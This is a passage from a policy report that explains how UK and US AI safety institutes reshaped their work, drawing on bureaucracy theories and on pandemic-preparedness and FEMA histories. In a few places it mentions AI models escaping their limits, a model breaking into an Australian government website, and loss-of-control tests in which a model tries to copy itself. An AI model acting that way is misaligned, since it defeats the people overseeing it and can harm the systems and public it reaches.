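Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010) that an agency's power depends on its reputation among audiences such as politicians, companies, scientists and journalists. If these audiences think an agency can do something valuable that nobody else can, politicians will often defer to it even when they would prefer a different policy.

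Leaders therefore protect their agency's reputation for unique competence. They favour work that displays this competence and avoid work that a rival could do equally well or that might fail publicly. Carpenter's main example is the Food and Drug Administration, which became famous in the early 1960s for keeping thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. An agency with that reputation has more to lose by approving a harmful drug than by delaying a useful one.

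The theory predicts that AI institutes will prefer tests that need secret knowledge or early access to models. The UK institute's tests of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model fit this prediction, whereas anyone with a chatbot can test the career advice it gives.

The theory makes it harder to explain why the institute gave up pre-release bias testing, because few outside researchers could do it. If reputation alone had guided the institute, it might have kept this work and left tests of public chatbots to universities.

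The US centre's reputation did not protect it much either. The White House stopped it from publishing assessments, even though OpenAI supported the centre. But this is a weak test of Carpenter's theory, because the agencies in his books built their reputations over decades and the centre was less than three years old.

### Political control

Many theories of political control treat politicians as principals, who delegate tasks, and agencies as agents, who carry them out. The principal can't watch everything the agent does, and the agent may have different aims.

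*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) applies this idea to the coalition of politicians who pass a law and the agency that implements it. The politicians can control the agency by monitoring it and punishing disobedience. Monitoring takes time, so they often wait for a "fire alarm", a complaint from a group the law was supposed to help. But a complaint only helps if politicians can do something about the problem.

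Elected officials often can't reverse an agency's policy change. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president agree on a compromise, and the agency then moves policy closer to what the president wants. Congress would need the president's signature to restore the compromise, but he prefers the new policy. In this simple version of the model, which leaves out Congress's power to override a veto, the agency's policy stands as long as at least one of the three prefers it to the original compromise.

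Even if all three dislike what the agency did, they are unlikely to agree on the old compromise again, because they are now bargaining from a different starting point, which changes what each will accept.

#### Control in advance

Politicians therefore have a reason to limit an agency before it acts. They can do this through its structure (who has money and authority) and its process (the rules for making decisions). For example, drug companies had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, whereas regulators had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. That difference in the burden of proof gave chemical companies more influence. Slow procedures also give politicians time to object before a policy changes.

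McCubbins and colleagues make three predictions about how politicians design agencies:

- The agency will face the same political pressures as the politicians did when they passed the law.
- Its procedures will favour the groups that the winning coalition wanted to help.
- It will change course when those groups change their minds, without needing a new law.

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), political scientist Terry Moe argued that an agency can be ineffective because politicians designed it that way. Its opponents often have enough votes to demand features that weaken it. Its supporters may weaken it too, because they fear losing the next election and write rigid rules to stop their successors from redirecting it.

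One study contradicts the prediction about favoured groups. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how a federal agency reformed the fees that Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people, pays to doctors. During public consultation, the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. But the study covers only one procedure, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

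#### How it applies to the institutes

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has its own law protecting its remit, so a minister or president could change its work without assembling a new coalition. McCubbins and colleagues also note that presidents have an advantage over Congress because they can appoint and fire the heads of executive agencies. The White House used this power at the centre in 2026.

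The theory implies that work without a legal basis should change quickly under new leaders, while work that a law requires should change slowly. This fits events in the United States, where Lutnick gave the centre new duties less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office. More than a year after Trump told NIST to revise its AI risk framework, which Congress had ordered, the agency had still not replaced it, though such a revision would be slow anyway.

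Legal protection would probably be weaker in Britain. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so it needs fewer people's agreement to change a law than an American president does.

Political control would be a poor explanation for a change in an institute's work if the change came before politicians intervened or went against their instructions. The UK institute was turning towards other effects on users in February 2024, so the ministers' announcement a year later can't have caused that shift. Staff are also unlikely to have been anticipating those ministers' wishes, because a different party was in government at the time.

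### Rewards and measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding good work can make an organisation perform worse. Its first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The reward might make teachers work harder but neglect creative thinking and curiosity, which standardised tests don't measure. A fixed salary could therefore produce better teaching overall.

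#### The model

Suppose an agent divides effort between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂. The effort produces a benefit B for the principal and a personal cost C for the agent. The principal can measure task 1, but with random error of variance σ². Nobody can measure task 2. The principal therefore pays a fixed salary plus a reward α for each unit of measured work on task 1.

The agent adds effort to task 1 until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward, α. Task 2 earns no reward, so the agent works on it only until further effort stops being worthwhile for its own sake. The model therefore has to assume that agents would do some of this work without extra pay.

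The principal chooses α to maximise B − C − ½rα²σ², where r is how much the agent dislikes risk. The last term is the cost of letting somebody's pay depend partly on luck. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The symbols with subscripts have these meanings:

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task.
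- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the agent.
- C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort task 2 loses for each extra unit of effort on task 1. The numerator is therefore the value of more work on task 1 minus the value of the work lost on task 2. The reward is smaller when the measurements are noisy or the agent dislikes risk, because both increase the denominator.

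#### A capability test and a fairness study

Imagine a researcher who divides part of each month between a capability test and a fairness study. A minister can measure progress on the test but can't judge the quality of the study. The following numbers are invented. The researcher's cost, with effort in days a month, is:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

The last two terms represent the researcher's own interest in the work. For this function, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so each extra day on the test takes half a day from the study. With no reward, the researcher spends four days on the test and four on the study.

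Suppose a day of testing is worth 6 points to the minister and the measurement is perfect, so σ² is zero. The formula becomes α = 6 − ½B₂. The table shows the best reward for three values of the fairness study.

| Value of a day on the study | Best reward for a day on the test | Days on the test | Days on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When a day on either task is worth 6 points, the best reward for testing still halves the time spent on the study. When a day on the study is worth 12 points, the minister should offer no reward for testing, even though the measurement is perfect. Two extra days of testing would add 12 points but take away a day of study, which is also worth 12. A minister who overlooked the study's value would offer a reward of 6, and the researcher would abandon the study.

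Noisy measurement would help the study in this example. If both tasks are worth 6 points a day and rσ² is 4, the formula's denominator is 4, so the best reward falls from 3 to 0.75. The researcher then spends five days on the test and three and a half on the study.

The result also changes if the tasks help each other. With C₁₂ at −½ and both tasks worth 6, the best reward rises to 9, because more testing now also leads to more study. Similarly, the UK institute may have found persuasion research easier to keep because it expected that research to help with work on cyber-attacks too.

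#### Do institutes face these rewards?

Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. Employees can have weaker incentives to sell, so they have less reason to neglect other useful work. The Nobel Prize (2018) summary of Holmstrom's research also concludes that weak incentives may be best when some tasks are hard to monitor.

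Politicians can reward an agency with money or new powers, and punish it with budget cuts or hostile hearings. AI researchers also have careers to think about, and a clear test result may impress a future employer more than a disputed finding about fairness. The effect of these incentives is harder to predict than that of a sales commission, because governments don't pay researchers for each dangerous capability they find.

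The multitask model implies that institutes will shift effort towards work whose results their overseers can easily see. This prediction would fail if people found a good measure of societal harm and an institute could earn rewards for improving its results on that measure, but it still didn't shift effort towards reducing the harm.

Bias may be no harder to measure than security risks. The career-advice experiment produced simple percentages, but it was difficult to judge how much harm they implied. Similarly, an institute can count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, but nobody can tell how many real attacks the test helped prevent.

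Loss of control is also difficult to measure, yet the UK institute published much more on it after 2025, which counts against a simple version of the theory. But how easy a subject is to measure depends partly on how much work people have put into measuring it, and researchers had turned part of this one into tasks with success rates, such as having a model try to copy itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can steer employees by restricting their other activities, and that this is most useful when the main job is hard to measure. Excluding bias from the institute's work could have worked this way. If ministers couldn't tell how well the institute was protecting the country, they could at least stop it spending time on subjects they considered less important.

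### Secondary goals

Biber combines the economics of measurement with Wilson's work on missions. He argues that agencies neglect secondary goals that are hard to measure and conflict with the main goal. This can happen even when officials and politicians agree about what matters, because politicians still judge officials by the visible parts of their work.

An agency could try to solve the problem by finding better measures, but Biber gives several reasons why it might not:

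- Some things are very hard or expensive to count. One researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking a single major bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year.
- Other goals, such as preserving scenic beauty, involve subjective judgements.
- Agencies often pay less than private employers, so they attract people with a clear mission and may be reluctant to dilute it.
- Old habits and professional training can persist after the law changes.

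The last two reasons could easily apply to an AI institute. Its researchers could often earn more at an AI company, and some join because they worry about catastrophic risks. They may have little interest in spending years on job recommendations.

#### The Forest Service

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress first told the service to protect water supplies and produce timber, then added wildlife, recreation and other goals in 1960 and more detailed environmental requirements in a 1976 law. But the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. It was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which lives in old forests, even though biologists had begun to worry about the bird. In a 1990 survey, the service's own employees said that it concentrated heavily on timber.

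Political pressure may explain much of this. Biber acknowledges that congressional budget committees and President Ronald Reagan pushed for more timber. The Forest Service may have been doing what the politicians who controlled its money wanted, even though the law gave it broader goals.

#### What it predicts for AI institutes

If an institute treats societal harms as a secondary goal, Biber's theory implies that this work will fade even if nobody orders the institute to stop. It also implies that the institute will be slow to develop better measures of those harms. The theory would be wrong if a security institute kept doing societal work for many years, even though that work was hard to measure and competed with its main job.

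The evidence from the UK institute is mixed. The institute published no full follow-up to its bias experiments in the year before ministers excluded the subject. But it had itself designed the career-advice experiment to try to measure a societal harm, and it started its Societal Resilience work after ministers put "Security" in its name. The US centre is less informative because it never had much societal work to neglect.

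Japan's institute will offer a better test. Officials want it both to help investigate discrimination by AI under a law passed in 2025 and to test models for hacking. If the investigations fall behind even though no minister opposes them, that would support Biber's argument.

### Public attention

Anthony Downs, an economist, described the "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. Experts usually know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they demand a solution. Their interest fades as they learn how much the solution would cost, or when another problem draws their attention. Agencies created to address the problem tend to survive, however, and may keep working on it after most people have stopped thinking about it.

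Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied similar bursts of attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and found that policy often stays stable for years and then changes suddenly. Sudden change can happen when people start to see an issue differently or when different officials take charge of it. Both happened to AI testing in the United States, as politicians increasingly treated it as a security matter and the White House took more control.

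If an institute chooses its work according to what gets attention, its output should rise after prominent incidents and fall when interest fades. The US centre's guidance on control incidents fits this pattern because it followed the incidents of summer 2026. But the UK institute was already publishing more on loss of control in 2025.

### Predictions and evidence

Most of these theories predict that a small security institute would give up work on bias, so the UK institute's decision to do so can't show which theory is correct. The timing is more useful, because time spent on bias should have fallen before ministers spoke if staff, reputation or measurement drove the change, and afterwards if ministers did. Monthly records of staff time could show which happened, but the institute hasn't published any.

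A future minister could create another test by lifting the exclusion. If political control matters most, work on bias should return when ministers request and fund it. If Wilson is right, little of that work will return until the institute also hires people who want to do it.

| Theory | Prediction | UK institute | US centre | Where it agrees with another theory | Observation that would separate them |
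|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and early tasks (Wilson) | Early hiring shapes later work | Fits: persuasion research survived | Partly fits: security tests continued, but work on Chinese narratives was new | With Biber, that old priorities persist | Whether neglected work revives when new staff arrive but measurement doesn't improve |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Work that only the institute can do grows | Partly fits: weapons and hacking tests stayed, but bias tests before release went | Partly fits: it had rare expertise but lost control of publication | With Holmstrom and Milgrom, that capability tests attract effort | Whether the institute drops an easily measured task once universities can do it too |
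| Political control (McCubbins and colleagues, Moe) | Work changes after politicians intervene | Partly fits: a crime team followed, but interest in bias had already faded | Fits: new duties led to reports on Chinese models | With attention cycles, that change can be sudden | Whether work changes after an order that no public alarm preceded |
| Measurement (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Effort moves to visible, rewarded results | Unclear: bias gaps were easy to count, and loss of control grew | Unclear: most test results are private | With Biber, that work which is hard to measure suffers | Whether effort moves soon after a better measure appears |
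| Secondary goals (Biber) | Competing goals that are hard to measure fade without orders | Partly fits: bias faded, but other societal work continued | Little evidence: it had few such goals | With Holmstrom and Milgrom, that work which is hard to measure suffers | Whether priorities stay the same for years after a better measure appears |
| Attention cycles (Downs, Baumgartner and Jones) | Work follows public alarm | Mostly doesn't fit: loss-of-control work grew before the 2026 incidents | Partly fits: guidance followed the incidents | With political control, that change can be sudden | Whether work shrinks when attention fades but instructions stay the same |

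## What happened to pandemic preparedness before COVID-19?

In the decade before COVID-19, the American and British governments let much of their pandemic preparation deteriorate. They cut grants, failed to replace supplies and moved staff to more urgent work, although officials in both countries had warned of a severe pandemic. How much this worsened the outcome is less clear, because some countries that seemed well prepared did badly.

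### Federal grants to states and hospitals

Congress expanded its support for emergency health work after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants go to state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals plan for disasters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), hospitals received $135 million at first, while the American Hospital Association estimated in 2003 that they needed over $11 billion to prepare for the aftermath of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The association had an incentive to estimate high, but even a tenth of its figure would have been about eight times the initial funding.

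| Fiscal year | Grants to states | Grants to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | $135 million |
| 2003 | $939 million | $515 million |
| 2013 | $584 million | $332 million |
| 2014 | $612 million | $229 million |
| 2016 | $651 million | $255 million |
| 2019 | $675 million | $265 million |
| 2020 | $675 million | $276 million |
| 2021 | $695 million | $280 million |

Most of these figures come from two reports by Trust for America's Health, a non-profit that campaigns for more public health spending. Both are titled *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020; McKillop and Lieberman, 2021). The 2016 figures come from i360Gov's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The 2013 figures come from HHS, the federal health department, and the 2014 figures from DoveMed's *HHS grants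 bolster health care and public health disaster preparedness*. The figures for 2013 and 2014 are awards to recipients, so they may be slightly lower than the sums Congress approved.

After inflation, the state grants lost about half their value between 2003 and 2021, and the hospital grants nearly two-thirds. Some decline was reasonable, because states had used early money to set up laboratories, which they didn't need to do every year. But McKillop and Lieberman also found that local health departments lost about 16% of their staff between 2008 and 2019, and state agencies nearly 10% between 2012 and 2019. Some departments were still sending data by fax when COVID-19 arrived.

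Presidents and Congress didn't always agree on the cuts. Donald Trump requested $258 million for hospitals in 2020, according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2019), and Congress provided $276 million. In March 2020, Congress's first emergency COVID-19 law provided $950 million for state and local responses, more than a year of regular state grants. States generally couldn't use emergency money to fix long-standing weaknesses, and it came too late to train people before the outbreak. This pattern fits the attention cycle that Anthony Downs described.

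### Masks and new viruses

The federal government also keeps a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, and never replaced most of them. In early March 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators. The health department thought the country could need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic, so the stockpile would have covered about 0.3% of that.

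Neither Barack Obama's administration nor Trump's refilled the stockpile. Its managers had a limited budget and gave priority to drugs and vaccines that hospitals couldn't buy on the open market. The New York Times reported in 2021 that nearly half the yearly budget had been spent on anthrax vaccines for most of the previous decade. Relying on the market for masks made sense for an attack on one city, when other places could still supply them, but it failed when hospitals around the world needed them at the same time.

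The government also ended PREDICT, a programme in which USAID, the American foreign aid agency, paid researchers to look for dangerous viruses in wild animals. From 2009 they worked in more than 30 countries, spent roughly $200 million and found about 1,000 new viruses. The funding ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. USAID told critics that the programme had completed its second planned five-year phase and that a successor was on the way. In April 2020 the agency gave PREDICT a six-month emergency extension.

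PREDICT would probably not have stopped COVID-19. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that cataloguing animal viruses can't show which one will cause a pandemic, and that governments should watch for infections in people instead. But PREDICT had trained thousands of people to detect unfamiliar viruses, which is useful even if nobody can predict the next outbreak.

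### Closed or merged?

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Obama created a directorate for global health security and biodefence on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, ended the directorate as a separate unit. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and Bolton did not replace him.

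Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in The Washington Post in March 2020 that Trump had closed the office, and argued that this had slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the directorate that took over the work, replied in the same newspaper three days later. He said that Bolton had merged three overlapping units on biodefence, arms control and weapons of mass destruction. He argued that the combined team was stronger and that its staff had kept working on pandemics.

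The two accounts are compatible on the facts. Some staff and duties survived, but the White House no longer had a senior official whose only job was to prepare for outbreaks. Neither account can show what a separate office would have achieved in January 2020, and its advice would still have needed the president's agreement.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's failures are better documented because a public inquiry could compel officials to give evidence. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*).

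The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment, which in 2020 would have meant up to 837,500 deaths. They also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they planned to cope with the deaths instead of preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning this way was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He had been in the job for a year and a half when the pandemic began and had not replaced the strategy.

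The health service had a second programme for rare and dangerous infections such as Ebola. It used contact tracing and strict isolation, but for very few patients. Its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Neither plan suited COVID-19, because stopping it required the Ebola programme's methods on the scale of the flu strategy.

### Exercise Cygnus and no-deal planning

Officials had several chances to notice this gap. In February 2016, they rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and drew up 12 actions. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone or produced the planned briefing on South Korea.

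Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days rehearsing the seventh week of a flu pandemic, in which 200,000 to 400,000 people would die. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

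In June 2020, after more than three years, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. Scotland did better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic struck. But completing all 22 would not have fixed the main weakness, which was that nobody had practised stopping the virus at the beginning, because the exercise started in week seven of the simulated outbreak.

Secrecy made the lessons less useful. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association learned about Exercise Alice from the inquiry in 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed what councils planned for.

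A government board set up to act on Cygnus did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. During that year, officials moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Scotland and Northern Ireland paused pandemic work for the same reason. But the board was already late before the transfers began. It had meant to finish by early 2018, and in August 2017 a senior official had warned that the health department was not committing enough resources.

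Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told Hallett that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19, and Michael Gove, another minister, agreed. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom ministers could move to the pandemic. It had also learned more about supply chains and stocked more critical medicines. These were advantages once the emergency began, but the extra staff couldn't make up for the lack of a mass testing system.

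Ministers have accepted part of Hallett's advice on openness. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says they will aim to publish the findings of the largest exercises within three months, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. They warned that a full public report might take up to 12 months.

### Do voters reward preparation?

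Between 2009 and January 2020, the British government committed about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as an outbreak began. It then spent an estimated £376 billion because of COVID-19. The ratio of these figures isn't the return on preparedness, since no research project could have saved the whole sum. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tried to estimate this return directly for natural disasters and to find out why governments spend so little on prevention.

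They combined data on elections, federal spending and disaster damage for almost all of America's 3,141 counties. The elections were the five presidential contests from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and hurricane planning. For each county they modelled the vote for the president's party:

Vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error

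The county effect controls for lasting differences between places, and the year effect controls for national conditions such as economic growth. Spending and damage cover the three years before each election. Both enter the equation as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person, which keeps a few huge payments from dominating the result.

In a version with extra controls, the coefficient on relief, β₂, was 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would add 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the party's vote, at roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presidents thus had an electoral reason to pay for relief but not for preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

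#### The return on a dollar

Healy and Malhotra used a second equation to compare damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more spending reduced damage by 0.105%. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
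- Dividing the first by the second gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in one election cycle.

Flood defences and training keep working longer than that. Healy and Malhotra estimated a total return of about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and that preparations lose 6% of their value each year.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that implies a return in one cycle of about $1.60 to $13 for each dollar, before any benefit in later years. It is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar might do less if governments had already funded the most urgent projects. Above all, the figure comes from floods, storms and similar hazards, so it can't be taken as the return on pandemic planning, let alone on tests of AI models.

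Voters may reward a government for sending them money, rather than because they are short-sighted. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from relief with shared benefits, such as clearing debris, only the individual payments won votes. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Both findings can be right, because people may support flood defences when asked about them and still vote on other issues.

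### Did preparedness scores predict outcomes?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second, with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th. Within a year, New Zealand had nearly eliminated COVID-19 within its borders, while Britain had recorded tens of thousands of deaths and the United States hundreds of thousands.

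In a 2022 *Lancet* study, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tested preparedness scores against data from 177 countries and territories. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful link between the scores and either infection rates or death rates among infected people. Trust was a better predictor. Places where people had more trust in the government and each other had fewer infections, although the comparison can't prove that trust was the cause.

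Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped produce the index, defended it in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They argued that earlier studies had relied on reported deaths, which make countries with poor testing look good, and had not properly accounted for older populations. When they used excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, though the United States was still an outlier.

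The later study doesn't fully overturn the earlier one, because they measured different outcomes. Together they suggest that laboratories and plans help, but that a score for what a country has is a poor guide to whether its leaders will use it. Hallett's findings support this. Britain had a written strategy, but officials virtually abandoned it as soon as the virus arrived.

### The office that Congress created

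Joe Biden restored the National Security Council directorate in January 2021 and put Cameron back in charge. In December 2022 Congress passed a law creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The law was supposed to stop a future president from dissolving the office in a reorganisation, as Bolton had done with the directorate. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, became its first director in 2023, and his staff coordinated work on bird flu, among other things.

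Congress had established the office by law, but it could not make a president fill the posts or listen to the advice. After Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, he left the law in place but did not keep the office staffed, and press reports that year described it as almost empty. Gerald Parker, a veteran official who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned in July.

The grants followed a similar course. The state programme had recovered to $735 million by 2024, according to Trust for America's Health, still less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. For 2026, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Trump asked Congress to abolish the $240 million hospital programme. According to E&E News, his budget described it as "wasteful and unfocused" and proposed that states pay for hospital preparedness themselves.

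### How AI institutes compare

AI institutes most resemble the pandemic offices in that they can lose their purpose without closing. Morrison could truthfully say that pandemic staff still had jobs, just as the US centre still tests models after losing much of its influence. In both cases, the useful evidence is how many people do the work and whether anyone acts on their results. The White House pandemic office also shows that a law may not be enough to protect an AI institute.

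Cygnus is a warning for institutes that mainly produce findings. Officials correctly identified Britain's weaknesses but did not fix most of them, partly because no one outside government could see the list. The UK institute can't make developers fix the weaknesses it finds, but publishing its results lets other people check whether they have been fixed. The 2026 restrictions on the US centre made such checks harder.

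The UK institute is also now part of the Cabinet Office, which set pandemic work aside for Yellowhammer. A department at the centre of government can get ministers' attention quickly, but it has to supply staff for each new emergency. The institute's technical specialists would be harder to redeploy than general civil servants, though its policy staff would be easy to move.

The largest difference is that AI incidents happen more often than pandemics. Eleven years passed between swine flu and COVID-19, long enough for most ministers and many officials to change jobs. An OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government website and the attack on Britain's pensions ministry came to light within about two months of each other in 2026. Frequent incidents make it harder for ministers to forget the subject. They also give institutes repeated chances to check whether their tests predict real behaviour,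 whereas the health security index could be checked this way only once.

Hallett found that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 had given British governments a false sense of security, and a run of AI incidents with limited damage could do the same. Visible events also draw money towards similar threats, as when the anthrax letters shifted American stockpile spending towards anthrax. In 2026 most of the AI incidents that made headlines involved hacking or agents that escaped their limits. Biased career advice from a chatbot may affect far more people, but no single conversation looks like an incident, so the attention to incidents does little for research on such bias.

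## What happened to ordinary disaster work when FEMA was given a security mission?

After the September 2001 attacks, the US government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new security department. The government also put most new money for local emergency services into preparing for terrorism. FEMA still had to deal with floods and hurricanes, but with less control over grants and planning. When Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the agency could not cope. The shift to security was one reason, though several others had little to do with terrorism.

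### One plan for every disaster

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging smaller agencies. Perrow (2006) writes in *The Disaster after 9/11* that FEMA at first worried little about terrorism beyond threats from domestic radicals. Much of its early work concerned nuclear war. After FEMA responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, President Bill Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, an experienced disaster manager, who made natural disasters the priority.

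FEMA used an "all-hazards" approach. Most emergencies require many of the same tasks, such as evacuating people, running shelters and restoring power, so planners prepare for those tasks instead of writing a separate plan for each cause. Terrorism was already one of the hazards, according to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September had combined familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

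FEMA's Project Impact programme also helped communities reduce damage before a disaster struck. In February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's administration proposed ending the programme, so some of FEMA's ordinary work was losing support before terrorism became the priority.

### Where the money went

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002, and FEMA became part of it in March 2003. FEMA's director, who had reported to the president, now reported to the secretary of homeland security.

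The main security job went to another office, however. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the administration had wanted FEMA to run preparedness for both terrorism and other disasters, but Congress gave terrorism to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department, and left FEMA with "nonterrorist-related disasters". The terrorism office managed about $10.5 billion in grants to emergency services from 2002 to 2005, according to GAO testimony also titled *Homeland Security* (2005).

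GAO divided the department's 2005 grants for police, fire and other emergency services by purpose:

| Programme | Purpose | Funding in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grants | Terrorism | About $1.1 billion |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | Terrorism | $885 million |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | Terrorism | $400 million |
| Assistance to Firefighters | All hazards | $715 million |
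| Emergency Management Performance Grants | All hazards | $180 million |
| Other programmes | All hazards | $65 million |

Terrorism programmes received almost three of every four grant dollars. In 2001, the forerunners of the two largest had received only about $130 million between them. All-hazards grants also grew over the next four years, though more slowly, so the new security money did not come from cutting them. In 2006, however, the administration proposed raising terrorism grants to $2.6 billion and cutting all-hazards grants by a quarter, to about $720 million.

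DHS also based its planning mostly on terrorist attacks. It started from 15 emergency scenarios, 12 of them attacks, and did not rank them by risk. It used these to identify 36 capabilities that emergency services would need. GAO found that 30 of the capabilities, including search and rescue, were useful in any disaster. The other six were mainly for preventing attacks. Planning for terrorism therefore did less harm to general preparedness than the choice of scenarios suggests.

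The effect on practice was greater. Alabama officials said federal funding rules made them use a terrorism scenario in almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year. GAO interviewed 69 local emergency departments. Of the 39 that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 said these did not focus on all hazards. The departments were not a random sample, and they had an interest in looser rules. Still, they sensibly wanted equipment they could use every week, and one official worried about specialised gear "rotting on the shelf". DHS told GAO it had allowed more flexibility in 2005.

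GAO could not say whether communities had become better or worse prepared overall, because there were no common standards for measuring it.

### The argument of "Crisis Bureaucracy"

The usual explanation for the merger is that Bush wanted better security. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that he also used it to weaken domestic programmes that would have been hard to cut openly.

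They first argue that open cuts are politically risky. Ronald Reagan's administration tried to weaken environmental and safety rules in the 1980s, but the courts blocked its attempt to drop a car-safety rule, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency resigned under pressure. A quieter method is to give an agency more duties without enough money to carry them out. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007), a shorter paper on the same theme, gives the federal firearms bureau as an example. Lawmakers pushed the bureau to investigate more gun crimes with few extra staff. The share of licensed gun dealers it inspected fell from 54.7% in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998.

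A crisis makes it easier for a president to shrink older programmes while appearing to strengthen security. In 2002 few politicians wanted to oppose a department for fighting terrorism, and few voters were thinking about older work such as fisheries inspections. Bush promised that merging 22 agencies into the new department would need no new money, so the agencies had to take staff and money for security from their older work. Their managers also knew that the public would judge them on terrorism.

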